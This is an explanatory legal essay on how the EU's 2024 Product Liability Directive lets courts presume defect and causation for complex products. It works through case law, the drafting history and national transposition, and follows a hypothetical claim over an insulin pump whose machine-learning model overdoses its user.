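# Presumptions of defect and causation for complex products in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive

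## Why defects in complex products are hard to prove, and how the EU changed the rule

Product liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone or damages their property. In the European Union, the main rules come from a directive, a type of law that requires member states to achieve a result but leaves them to write the rules into their own statutes, a step called transposition. The first, Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), has governed the field for four decades. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the 2024 Directive, is its successor. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 and expressly covers software as a product.

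The 1985 and 2024 Directives both require a manufacturer to pay compensation for harm from a defective product even if it took every care, but their rules on proof differ considerably. Under the complexity presumption in Article 10 of the 2024 Directive, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, typically because the product is technically or scientifically complex.

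### What a claimant had to prove under the 1985 Directive

According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), as production grew more technical during the 20th century, injured people found it very hard to show what a manufacturer had done wrong. The 1985 Directive therefore based liability on a defect in the product instead of fault. The claimant, who could be the owner or a bystander, had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Damage meant death, personal injury, or harm to consumer property worth more than EUR 500. A product was defective if it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given its presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time at which it went into circulation.

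If a stepladder's rung breaks and the user falls and breaks a wrist, medical records prove the damage. An engineer cuts through the rung and finds a bad weld, which proves the defect, and the fall from the broken rung establishes the causal link. But if one engineer blames the weld and another blames overloading, the judge may be unable to decide between them. The burden of proof determines who loses in that situation, and the 1985 Directive placed it on the claimant.

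The standard of proof is a separate rule, set by national law, for how convinced the judge must be before treating the bad weld as a fact. An Irish court asks whether the fact is more likely than not, while a German court requires something much closer to certainty. A rebuttable presumption changes what the claimant must prove. If the law requires a judge to treat any ladder that breaches a mandatory strength requirement as defective, the claimant need only prove the breach, and the manufacturer must then show that the ladder was safe.

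An ordinary expert can examine a ladder for defects in an afternoon, but complex products are harder to assess. The Commission's 2018 evaluation of the 1985 Directive found it effective on the whole, but found the burden of proof challenging in complex cases. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) lists pharmaceuticals, smart products and products with AI as examples. Under the 1985 Directive, claimants did not have to investigate the manufacturer's conduct, but investigating the product was becoming just as hard.

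### Why machine learning makes proof harder

In the year of the proposal, five researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre worked through some hypothetical accidents in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi et al., 2022). In the first, a fleet of autonomous robots is cleaning a pedestrian zone. Someone parks a colourful baby stroller in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner and turns to look at a shop window. A robot drives into the stroller, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

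There are many possible explanations. The vision model may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. Vandals may have stuck printed patterns on the banner to fool the model, or jammed the robot's sensors, or someone may have hacked one of its control units. If the vision model did fail, that failure could itself have several causes. A recent update might have raised the confidence level required to treat a detection as a real obstacle, because earlier versions detected too many false obstacles and left patches of street dirty. The supplier might have been slow to send out a fix, or the operator slow to install it. The employee monitoring the fleet from a control room might have missed the warning signs.

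In the paper's example, the claimant has an expert with access to the logs and technical documents, which is a generous assumption. The expert might find that the stroller is missing from the robot's list of detected objects and that the raw sensor data look sound, which makes jamming unlikely. These findings are enough for a prima facie case, which stands until the other side answers it. But they do not rule out that the stroller was left without its brake on and rolled into the robot's path. The manufacturer might also show that the same robot stops in time in an almost identical scene under slightly different light.

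Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how trained models work. A model learns statistical associations from data, so nobody can point to a line of code that explains the missed stroller, and a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output. The failure is even harder to explain in their second case, in which a delivery drone hits a child while landing. The drone's software may be a single model that turns camera input into rotor commands, with no intermediate list of obstacles for an expert to read.

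The strength of the stroller example depends on whom the claimant sues. The paper assumes a claim against the suppliers of the individual AI components, which it calls the worst case because the claimant must find the part that failed. The claimant would have a stronger case against the maker of the whole robot, since a cleaning machine that runs into a parked stroller arguably lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, whichever module was at fault. The claimant would still have to prove that the robot hit the stroller and not the reverse. The paper's more robust point is that access to evidence may not be enough, since a claimant can have every log and still not meet the standard of proof.

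### What the Court of Justice had already allowed

The 1985 Directive had no presumptions to help in such cases, but national courts had some leeway. The European Commission noted in its impact assessment that the EU Court of Justice had endorsed national rules of evidence meant to ease the burden of proof. Two judgments show how far that endorsement went.

*Boston Scientific* (2015) concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The manufacturer had discovered that a component in certain models might fail and had warned doctors. German health insurers then sued to recover the cost of replacement operations, although nobody had shown that the devices removed from these patients were faulty. The Court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that the individual product has the defect.

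The ruling removed a large obstacle, but it had limits. The Court relied on the very high safety expectations of patients whose lives depend on a device and on the abnormal potential for harm when one fails, so the ruling does not automatically apply to, say, a toaster with a raised failure rate. It also concerned only the defect, and the insurers could recover the cost of an operation only if the defect had made it necessary.

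The legislators later put a version of this idea into a recital of the new law, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain its articles. In the negotiated text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the recital lets a court find a product defective without proof of an actual defect if it belongs to the same series as one "already proven to be defective". This is a little narrower than the Court's "potential defect", but it could still matter a good deal for software, because every copy of a release is the same.

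*Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) dealt with causation. A Frenchman received a hepatitis B vaccine in 1998 and 1999, was ill with multiple sclerosis by 2000, and died in 2011. Medical research neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease. His family relied on the short time between the injections and the first symptoms, the absence of the disease in his and his family's history, and the number of similar cases on record. The Court allowed national judges to find both defect and causation from such circumstantial evidence if it was serious, specific and consistent and made the vaccine the most plausible explanation for his illness.

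However, the Court held that a national rule under which a fixed list of such facts always established causation would breach the 1985 Directive, because it would in effect shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer could rebut the presumption. Judges could therefore draw inferences case by case, but national parliaments and supreme courts could not turn those inferences into a general presumption unless the EU changed its own rule.

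### From the 2022 proposal to the final wording

The calls for change came from several quarters. An expert group set up by the Commission reported in 2019 that the complexity and opacity of new digital technologies made it harder for victims to discover a defect and prove causation. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for liability rules adapted to the digital world, though without high costs and risks for small firms and start-ups. The Commission's impact assessment then compared two remedies, easing the burden of proof and reversing it. The proposal of 28 September 2022 took the milder one. (A parallel proposal, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault.)

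Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, each worked on the text during 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency draft compromise proposal* (2023) set out amendments for national delegations to discuss. In Parliament, the internal market and legal affairs committees shared the file, with Pascal Arimont and Vlad-Marius Botoş as rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive* (2023) followed on 12 October. The two sides reached a compromise on 14 December 2023. The version the Council sent out in January 2024 marks each change to the Commission's text, clause by clause, without attributing it to either institution.

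The complexity presumption was Article 9(4) in the proposal and is Article 10(4) in the final act.

| Point | Proposal, September 2022 | Final text, October 2024 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty | "due to technical or scientific complexity" | "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity" | Helps claimants: other causes of difficulty can count |
| Disclosure of evidence | In a recital only | "despite the disclosure of evidence in accordance with Article 9" | Helps manufacturers: the presumption is for difficulties that disclosure leaves in place |
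| The product's part in the harm | Claimant must show that "the product contributed to the damage" | No such condition | Helps claimants |
| What must be likely | That the product was defective or its defectiveness "a likely cause of the damage" | That the product is defective or "that there is a causal link" | Small: a recital in the compromise keeps "likely cause" |
| Quality of the evidence | "on the basis of sufficiently relevant evidence" | No such phrase | Helps claimants slightly |
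| Manufacturer's reply | Express right to contest the difficulties and the likelihood, and to rebut | Right to rebut | Small: a recital in the compromise lets defendants contest every element |

The change in the third row probably helped claimants most. The Commission's wording required a claimant to demonstrate that the product had contributed to the damage before relying on likelihood. Often nobody can demonstrate that when a disease has several possible causes, as in *Sanofi Pasteur*. The final text lets the claimant rely on likelihood for the whole causal link.

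The reference to disclosure, by contrast, makes things harder for some claimants. A claimant who has never asked the court to order documents from the manufacturer will find it harder to argue that proof is excessively difficult. The Commission's recital already made this point, and the negotiators gave it more force by moving it into the article.

The proposal let a court presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in "normal use". The final directive widened this to "reasonably foreseeable use", which helps claimants. Another change balances this by giving defendants a right to demand evidence, which the proposal gave only to claimants.

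Throughout, the EU refused to reverse the burden of proof. According to the recitals, the usual standard of proof often calls for a high degree of probability, and insisting on it in complex cases would undermine the right to compensation. But they also require the claimant to show that a defect or causal link is likely, so that the manufacturer does not start out having to prove its product safe.

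Parliament adopted its resolution on the directive on 12 March 2024, and the Council of the European Union (2024) later circulated a corrected text dated 17 September. The substance of the complexity presumption did not change during these last stages. The two institutions signed the act on 23 October 2024, and it entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

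### Start date and transposition

The Commission had wanted the new rules to apply twelve months after entry into force, and the compromise doubled this to twenty-four. The published text covered products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A corrigendum of 7 May 2026 changed this to after 8 December, so the 2024 Directive also covers products first supplied on 9 December. Products placed on the market on or before 8 December stay under the 1985 Directive and its heavier burden of proof. Because that directive ends a producer's liability ten years after a product goes into circulation, courts may receive claims under the old rule until late 2036.

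Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only three that had finished. Hungary's parliament acted in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. Twelve more states had draft laws. Another seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but not published a draft, and Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

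Germany has since moved from a draft to a law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for 8 October, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the bill had passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the law applies from 9 December and is the first thorough revision of German product liability since 1989. At least four of the 27 member states have now adopted laws, and the Netherlands and Slovakia were also on course to adopt theirs in the autumn.

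A directive binds governments, so a private person ordinarily cannot rely on it directly against a private company. If a member state is late in passing the national law that implements the 2024 Directive, claimants there can, until it does, only ask the court to interpret existing rules in line with the Directive, as far as the wording of those rules permits.

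## How a claimant obtains a presumption of defect or causation

An invented case illustrates the whole procedure. Marta has type 1 diabetes and buys an insulin pump in the spring of 2027. A machine-learning model in the pump takes a reading from her glucose sensor every few minutes and sets the insulin dose. One night the pump delivers about twice what her doctor would have advised. Her blood sugar drops sharply, and she has a seizure, falls and breaks her collarbone.

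Marta sues the manufacturer. Article 10(1) requires her to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link to her national court's usual standard of proof. Hospital records prove the damage, but she has little evidence of the defect or the causal link. The manufacturer suggests that she entered a late snack into the pump but never ate it, or that the sensor, which she bought from another company, sent false readings. It adds that she went for a long run that evening. Exercise can lower blood sugar for hours, so she might have had the seizure anyway.

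### Disclosure comes first

Under Article 9, Marta can ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence at its disposal. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The threshold has to be low because she is asking for the evidence she would need to meet a higher one. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German federal government's bill to transpose the Directive, states in its attached explanation that a coherent claim is usually enough if concrete indications give it "a certain probability". The government took that test from competition law. Marta's hospital records and the dose history on the pump's screen should meet it.

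The court must then limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. The dose log, the sensor readings, the test results for that software version and reports of similar overdoses are all relevant to what happened that night. Under recital 42, in the text reproduced by EU Monitor, courts should avoid "non-specific searches", such as a demand for every internal email about the pump. The order can also cover documents that do not exist yet, if the manufacturer can compile them from material it holds. If the log is a file of unlabelled numbers, the court can require an understandable version, if the cost is proportionate.

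The order binds only the defendant, so Marta gets nothing from the sensor company unless she sues it too. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, Wagner (2026) regrets that claimants cannot demand documents from product safety authorities, to which manufacturers must report safety problems. The Directive also gives Marta no right to documents before she sues, although it leaves existing national rules on such early access in place. Wagner sees little need for such a right, because a manufacturer that expects a court order has a reason to show its documents early if they would deter a claimant from a hopeless suit.

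The manufacturer can also request evidence from Marta, such as the phone app in which she records her meals. If she refuses, the Directive provides no presumption against her and leaves any sanction to national law.

Requests will probably be common. The German government's cost estimate assumed that a request would be made in 10% of cases and that each would take half an hour of court time. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, doubted the 10% figure because claimants lose nothing by asking, and the half-hour figure because the questions will be complex.

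### Three ordinary routes to a presumed defect

If the manufacturer withholds the log, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the pump was defective. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, borrows the term "evidentiary impossibility" for Marta's position, in which she cannot prove the defect because her opponent has the evidence. The presumption also gives manufacturers a reason to comply. Under the German bill, it applies only to a defendant who defies a court order, so ignoring a letter from Marta's lawyer would not trigger it.

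This route gives the claimant a presumption of defect only. The bill contains no matching presumption of causation, as Schmidt-Kessel (2026) notes in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, another opinion for the same committee. A manufacturer that hides its log may therefore still be able to argue that the evening run caused the harm.

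If the pump never kept a log, the manufacturer has none to withhold. Article 10(2)(b) partly addresses this problem. It requires the court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law, and recital 46 applies this to products that lack logging equipment the law requires. The requirement must be meant to protect against the risk that harmed the claimant. In Marta's case, a legal cap on the hourly dose would meet that condition, but a rule on recycling the pump's battery would not.

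However, Article 7 already makes a product defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, and Wagner objects that a court cannot both find a defect and presume one. The choice of article matters to the manufacturer. If the pump lacks the required dose cap, Article 10 allows the company to argue that the pump was safe anyway, but Article 7 does not. Wagner thinks it would be risky for German law to choose between the two articles, and expects the Court of Justice to decide. Schmidt-Kessel expects the right of rebuttal to be of little use here, since the breach in itself makes the product defective.

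Rimkutė proposes a reading that gives both provisions a role. If the breach actually makes the product unsafe, the product is defective under Article 7. If the claimant shows only that the manufacturer broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, Article 10 supplies a rebuttable presumption. A missing dose cap is therefore a defect, because the cap is what stops an overdose, while a missing log raises only a presumption, because its absence does not itself cause an overdose. This reading fits the recital's own example well, but it is less favorable to claimants. To rule out rebuttal, Marta would have to prove that the breach made the pump unsafe, which she may be unable to do.

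The remaining route, in Article 10(2)(c), applies to an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes, and Rimkutė's is a cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates into its user. If Marta's pump had emptied its whole cartridge in ten minutes, the malfunction would be obvious without an expert. A double dose is harder to recognise as a malfunction, because the pump is supposed to vary the dose and sometimes to double it. Many errors by AI systems are likewise likely to look like ordinary outputs. Marta would also have to prove that the malfunction caused her injury, so the argument about the run would remain.

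Under recital 46, foreseeable use includes use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". (The German government's explanation has "unlawful" instead of "lawful", which looks like a slip.) Wearing the pump in bed after a run is plainly foreseeable use.

### From a defect to its typical harm

Under Article 10(3), the court must presume a causal link between the defect and the damage once it is established that the product is defective and that the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Under Recital 47, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. German judges already reason this way under their rules on prima facie evidence, and Schmidt-Kessel agrees with Wagner that the new provision paraphrases those rules.

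Suppose Marta proves that the model orders too much insulin whenever the sensor signal flickers. Too much insulin typically causes a collapse in blood sugar, so the court presumes that the defect caused hers, and the manufacturer has to show that the run was the cause instead. This presumption would not cover a rash under the pump's adhesive patch, because a rash is not typical of that defect.

The German government interprets the presumption as extending to the injury but not to the losses that result from it. Marta would still have to prove, without the presumption, that her broken collarbone cost her three months' wages, because the manufacturer knows no more about that than she does.

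It is unclear whether Article 10(3) also applies when the defect is itself only presumed. If it does, a court could presume a defect because a manufacturer hid its log, and then presume the causal link, even though Marta had proved neither. In favour of this reading, a presumption exists so that the court will treat a fact as settled until someone disproves it, and it would be odd to treat the defect as settled under Article 10(2) but not under Article 10(3). Against it, the drafters wrote "presumed" in Article 10(2) and "established" in Article 10(3), presumably for a reason. The court also has to know what the defect is to decide whether a seizure is typical of "the defect in question", and a presumption based on missing documents does not identify one.

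A middle position seems the most workable, in which a presumed defect counts for the purposes of Article 10(3) if the court can tell what kind of defect it is presuming. Schmidt-Kessel points to the German version of the complexity presumption, rather than Article 10(3), for a claimant whose opponent withholds evidence.

### The complexity presumption

Now suppose the manufacturer has disclosed everything and broken no safety rule, and the pump did not obviously malfunction. The log contains a snack entry that Marta does not remember making and a brief rise in the sensor readings. Neither seems to justify a double dose. Her expert feeds the same data into the model and gets the same dose, but cannot explain why. Several other users have reported similar incidents. The expert thinks a defect is the best explanation, but cannot rule out a faulty sensor.

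Because none of the ordinary routes is open to the claimant, she must rely on Article 10(4). It applies if she faces excessive difficulties of proof despite disclosure and the defect or causal link is likely. The judge has discretion in deciding whether these two conditions are met, but if they are, the words "shall presume" require the judge to apply the presumption.

Recital 48 lists factors for judging complexity:

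- the product, such as an innovative medical device
- the technology, such as machine learning
- the information and data that the claimant would have to analyse
- the causal link, such as one between a medicine and an illness, or one that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system

Marta's pump fits most of these almost word for word. But a complex product does not always make proof difficult. If it were clear from the log that a programmer had misplaced a decimal point, any competent engineer could explain the overdose, even though the pump would be just as complex. The court has to ask what Marta would need to prove and how hard that is with the documents she now has.

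Marta must give arguments for the difficulty, but she need not prove it. If her claim concerns an AI system, under the recital she does not have to explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. Requiring that explanation would defeat the rule's purpose, because a claimant who could show a judge exactly where the model's internals become unintelligible would hardly need the presumption. The manufacturer may still contest the difficulty, for instance by identifying a test that Marta's expert could have run.

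The relief applies separately to defect and causation. If only the defect is excessively difficult to prove, Marta needs to show only that a defect is likely, but she must still prove causation to the usual standard. If both are excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that each is likely.

Suppose Marta's evidence makes a defect 65% probable, and her court normally requires about 90%. She would lose under the ordinary rule, but under Article 10(4) she can succeed on the element of defect if 65% counts as likely. These numbers are only an illustration, as no EU rule sets a percentage and judges rarely use them.

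Causation may be just as uncertain. Suppose that, because of the run, there is only a 65% chance that the defect caused the seizure even if the pump was defective. The chance that the pump was defective and the defect caused the seizure is then 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. The manufacturer is probably not responsible, yet the court may presume both elements and Marta may win. The same problem arises in courts that ask only whether each fact is more likely than not, if they assess the elements one at a time. The effect shrinks when the same evidence supports both elements. If Marta had rested all evening, the chance that a defect caused the seizure might be 95%, and the combined chance about 62%.

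A manufacturer could object that Article 10(4) requires a likely causal link "between the defectiveness of the product and the damage", and that no such link can exist without a defect. On that reading, the probability of the link is 42%, which is not likely in any ordinary sense. The better reading is probably that the court first presumes the defect and then assesses the link on that assumption. Otherwise the words "or both" would add little, since anyone who showed a likely link would already have shown a likely defect.

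### How likely is "likely"?

Schmidt-Kessel cites an earlier article by Wagner for the view that a causal link is likely when its probability exceeds 50%. This is the natural meaning of "likely" and fits the recital, which contrasts the word with the "high degree of probability" that national courts often require. A much lower threshold would also come close to reversing the burden of proof, which the legislators said they wanted to avoid. The German bill offers some further support because it uses the same word, *wahrscheinlich*, for what a claimant must show here and for what a manufacturer must show when it argues that the defect probably arose after the sale. The English text of the Directive uses "likely" for the first and "probable" for the second.

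The main argument for a lower threshold is that, if "likely" means more than 50%, the complexity presumption makes the initial showing hardly any easier for claimants in countries such as Ireland, where 50% is already the threshold. But the presumption was arguably meant for courts with more demanding standards, and bringing them closer to the Irish position is a sensible aim for a harmonising law. According to the recital, the usual standard "often" calls for a high probability, which suggests the drafters knew that some countries require less. The 50% reading is stronger, but only the Court of Justice can make it uniform across the EU.

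Whatever the threshold, Marta presumably still has to prove the facts behind her estimate in the usual way. If the court doubts that the log is genuine, her estimate of a 65% chance of a defect won't help her.

### Must the claimant ask for disclosure?

Article 10(4) applies "despite the disclosure of evidence in accordance with Article 9". A manufacturer will read this as making disclosure a condition of the presumption, since a claimant who has not examined the log can hardly say how difficult proof would be with it.

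Requiring disclosure in every case, however, would produce strange results. Sometimes no document could help, as when scientists do not know whether a drug causes a disease. A court might also refuse disclosure as disproportionate, and the claimant should not lose the presumption for that. A literal reading would even let a manufacturer escape a presumption of causation by defying a disclosure order, because no disclosure would have occurred. Schmidt-Kessel describes the showing of likelihood as coming after disclosure "where applicable", and considers the presumption available against a defendant who withholds evidence. Both points imply that actual disclosure is not strictly necessary. Marta's lawyer should request it anyway, because if the manufacturer refused to comply, the defect would at least be presumed.

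### Differences in national wording

Article 3 forbids member states from adopting stricter or looser rules than the Directive's unless the Directive allows it, but the wording of their laws still differs.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 of § 20 of the German bill provide that a defect or causal link "is presumed" (*wird vermutet*). Paragraph 3, the complexity rule, uses *wird ausgegangen*, roughly "is assumed". The German government chose the different verb deliberately. It describes paragraph 3 as a rule on the standard of proof and expressly not a statutory presumption, so the claimant has to show that the defect or causal link is probable instead of proving it fully. Rimkutė also reads Article 10(4) of the Directive as lowering the standard. Schmidt-Kessel, however, calls paragraph 3 a rebuttable presumption like those in paragraphs 1 and 2.

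Whether the rule is a true presumption or merely lowers the standard of proof could decide a close case. If Marta has a true presumption, the manufacturer may have to prove to the usual standard that the pump was not defective, which in the illustration means reducing the probability of a defect from 65% to below 10%. If the rule merely lowers the standard of proof, reducing it to below 50% might be enough. Recital 48 supports the government, because it explains the rule as relief from the usual standard. The articles support Schmidt-Kessel, because they say the court "shall presume" and Article 10(5) gives the defendant a right to rebut "any of the presumptions", including this one.

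The government may not have intended such a gap. It left Article 10(5) out of the bill, reasoning that the German code of civil procedure already allows defendants to rebut "presumptions and assumptions" alike. Schmidt-Kessel proposes stating the right to rebut in the statute to remove doubt. These points concern the bill as introduced in February 2026, and the adopted law may differ.

The bill also keeps an exception for medicines. Injuries from most authorised medicines fall under Germany's separate medicines act, so § 20 often won't apply to the link between a drug and an illness, which is one of the recital's examples of complexity. Marta's pump is a device, so § 20 still covers it. If the insulin had been contaminated, her claim would probably have fallen under the medicines act.

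Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals differ from the Directive on the first condition. Both use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could open the presumption to more claimants. The Directive expressly lets member states depart from its rules on some points, such as the development risk defence, but not on this one. The two governments could argue that they have only expressed the same test in their own legal language. Manufacturers could answer that an easier test gives claimants a different level of protection, which Article 3 rules out. If the Court of Justice agreed with the manufacturers, Finnish and Swedish judges would have to interpret the milder wording as strictly as their language permits.

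## How an AI developer can answer a claim, and what the rule is expected to change

So far Marta has sued only the maker of her insulin pump. But a pump that runs on a machine-learning model can legally have several manufacturers, and some of them can raise defences that the others can't.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The Directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, has another firm design or make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Recital 13 includes software developers in this group, along with providers of AI systems as defined in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's main set of safety rules for AI. This applies whether the software runs on the pump or on a remote server.

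If the pump company licensed the dosing model from a specialist AI firm, the model is a component. If it makes the pump defective, both firms are liable, and Marta can recover the full sum from either. The AI firm is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the pump's design or the pump company's instructions. For example, the pump company might have ordered a model designed for a reading every minute, then fitted electronics that supply one only every five minutes.

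The glucose sensor, which Marta bought separately, is a harder case. A manufacturer is liable for another firm's defective component if it consented to the connection, but under recital 18, making the connection technically possible or recommending a brand does not by itself count as consent. The pump company can therefore deny responsibility for the sensor. It may still lose, because Article 7 requires a court to consider the foreseeable effect of other products on the pump, and a pump that doubles the dose after one odd sensor reading may itself be defective.

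A firm also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. If a medical software company retrained the dosing model and resold the pumps, Marta could sue that company. The company would have a defence if it proved that the defect lay in a part its modification had not affected.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting code on an open repository is not commercial in itself. The exemption doesn't apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in return and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It protects only the supplier of the free software, so if the pump company builds a volunteer's forecasting library into its product, the company is liable for defects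 in the library and the volunteer is not. Recital 14 describes open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. A free model whose licence forbids certain uses might therefore fall outside the exemption.

### When an update makes an old system a new product

If Marta had bought her pump in 2025, the 1985 Directive would govern her claim, unless the pump had later been substantially modified. Under recitals 39 and 40, a substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the modification, including when the modification comes from a software update or the continuous learning of an AI system.

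If product safety law sets a threshold for a substantial modification, that threshold applies. If it sets none, a change must meet both conditions in Article 4(18) to count as substantial. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing hazard or increase the risk. A patch that corrects the pump's clock meets neither condition. A 2028 update that lets an older pump give large doses without the wearer's confirmation could meet both, which would bring the pump under the 2024 Directive and start a new ten-year liability period.

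A developer could object that the article on the start date does not mention modifications, but the recitals make that a weak argument. Article 17 also expressly restarts the liability period after a substantial modification.

Continuous learning is harder to assess. A model's adaptation to its wearer is foreseen in the risk assessment. But if the model drifts over eighteen months towards doses that nobody anticipated, it may at some point become a new product, with no specific date for the change. Developers of such systems will need dated copies of the model to show which version was running at a given time.

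### Contesting the complexity presumption

The complexity presumption is the main threat to the pump company, but the company can contest it before it arises. At this stage, the company only has to keep the judge from accepting one of Marta's two conditions, excessive difficulty and likelihood. It does not have to prove that the pump was safe.

To dispute that proof is excessively difficult, the company could give Marta's expert a working copy of the model, the data from that night and the means to change one input at a time. If removing the brief rise in the sensor readings brings the dose back to normal, the expert has an explanation, and proof no longer looks excessively difficult. Marta must then prove the defect to the usual standard, but she may be able to do so using the same experiment. The company would also find it awkward to argue later that nobody could have discovered the defect.

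The company could contest the likelihood by investigating the similar incidents that other users reported. If it traced 30 out of 40 to one faulty batch of sensors, and Marta's sensor came from that batch, a defect in the model would no longer be the best explanation. She could reply that a pump should cope with a bad reading, since pumps of this kind always depend on sensors. The company could contest causation by pointing to readings that were already falling steeply after her run, before the pump delivered the dose.

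### Rebutting the presumption

If Marta satisfies both conditions, the company has to rebut the presumption under Article 10(5). How much it must prove depends on the unsettled question of whether the rule is a true presumption or only lowers the standard of proof.

The company has a reasonable chance of successfully contesting causation. Medical experts can estimate how far Marta's blood sugar would have fallen after the run with a correct dose. If she would probably have had the seizure anyway, the causal link is in doubt, even if nobody understands how the model works.

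Rebutting the presumption of defect is harder, because the model's opacity now hurts the defendant. Recital 48 justifies the presumption partly on the ground that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person. This is only partly true of a trained model. The company has the training data and the test results, but it may know no better than Marta's expert why the model doubled the dose. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), which set out the scope of a British review, describe AI as "opaque even to experts or AI developers", in a passage quoted by the law firm Freshfields. A million simulated nights without an overdose would show that failures are rare, but would not rule out a failure in this case.

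However, the company does not always need to explain the model. A defect is a lack of safety, so it would be enough to show that a careful specialist with the same readings and snack entry would have ordered a similar dose. That argument looks weak here, since Marta's own doctor would have advised about half as much. If it fails, the company bears the consequences of selling a model it cannot explain. Recital 32 supports that result because, under it, a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

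### The defences in Article 11

Under Article 11, a manufacturer whose defective product caused harm can avoid liability by proving one of the excuses the article lists. Some of these excuses will rarely matter to AI developers. The pump company is not liable for pumps it never placed on the market, such as prototypes stolen from its laboratory. It is also not liable if a legal requirement caused the defect, for example a compulsory dosing formula that turned out to be wrong, but complying with the law in general is not enough.

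A manufacturer can ordinarily avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect results from software, a missing safety update, a related digital service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. If Marta's pump was sound in the spring and an autumn update made it overreact to a flickering signal, the company is liable. It is also liable if the pump's model learned this behaviour after the sale.

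If the company had sent out a fix and Marta negligently failed to install it, Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse her compensation. It does not let the court reduce compensation on the ground that a hacker contributed to the harm by exploiting a defect in the pump.

Bitkom, a German digital industry association, proposed in its comments on the draft transposing law (*Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2025) that control should end at the latest when the developer discontinues the software. The Directive has no such cut-off. Its test is whether the developer is able to supply updates, so announcing the end of support may not help a company that could still supply them.

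The development risk defence is narrow. The company must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. Under recital 52, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible while the company controlled the product, whatever the company itself knew. If researchers had published a paper on dosing models that overreact to flickering signals, the defence would probably fail even if nobody at the company had read it. Because the company can update the pump, it also has to keep up with research after the sale.

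Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has succeeded with this defence in 40 years of the German product liability act. One reason is that Germany's Federal Court of Justice does not allow it for manufacturing faults, such as a bad weld in one ladder. Another is that the law already judges a product by the safety that was achievable when it was supplied, so the defence adds little. This record is an imperfect guide to AI cases, because AI developers can more plausibly argue that they could not foresee how their products would behave.

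A developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular failure. Marta would answer that everyone knew such models sometimes fail unpredictably. Her answer fits recital 32 better, although the Directive does not settle how specific the undiscoverable defect must be. The developer faces a further problem if the court has only presumed the defect, because it would have to prove that a defect nobody has yet identified was scientifically undiscoverable.

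Some member states do not allow the defence at all, and they may keep that position if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Other member states may exclude the defence only for specific categories of product and for reasons of public interest. The German bill keeps the defence and the existing exception for genetically modified organisms.

### Breaches of the AI Act

A breach of the AI Act could give a claimant the presumption of defect that follows from breaking a mandatory safety rule. Many of the Act's requirements for systems it classes as high-risk might count as such rules, including those on risk management, accuracy, human oversight and automatic logging. The accuracy requirement plausibly protects against the risk that harmed Marta, but a duty to register the system in a public database probably does not.

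Logging is the clearest example, since recital 46 mentions it. A developer therefore cannot improve its position by building a system that keeps no record of what it did.

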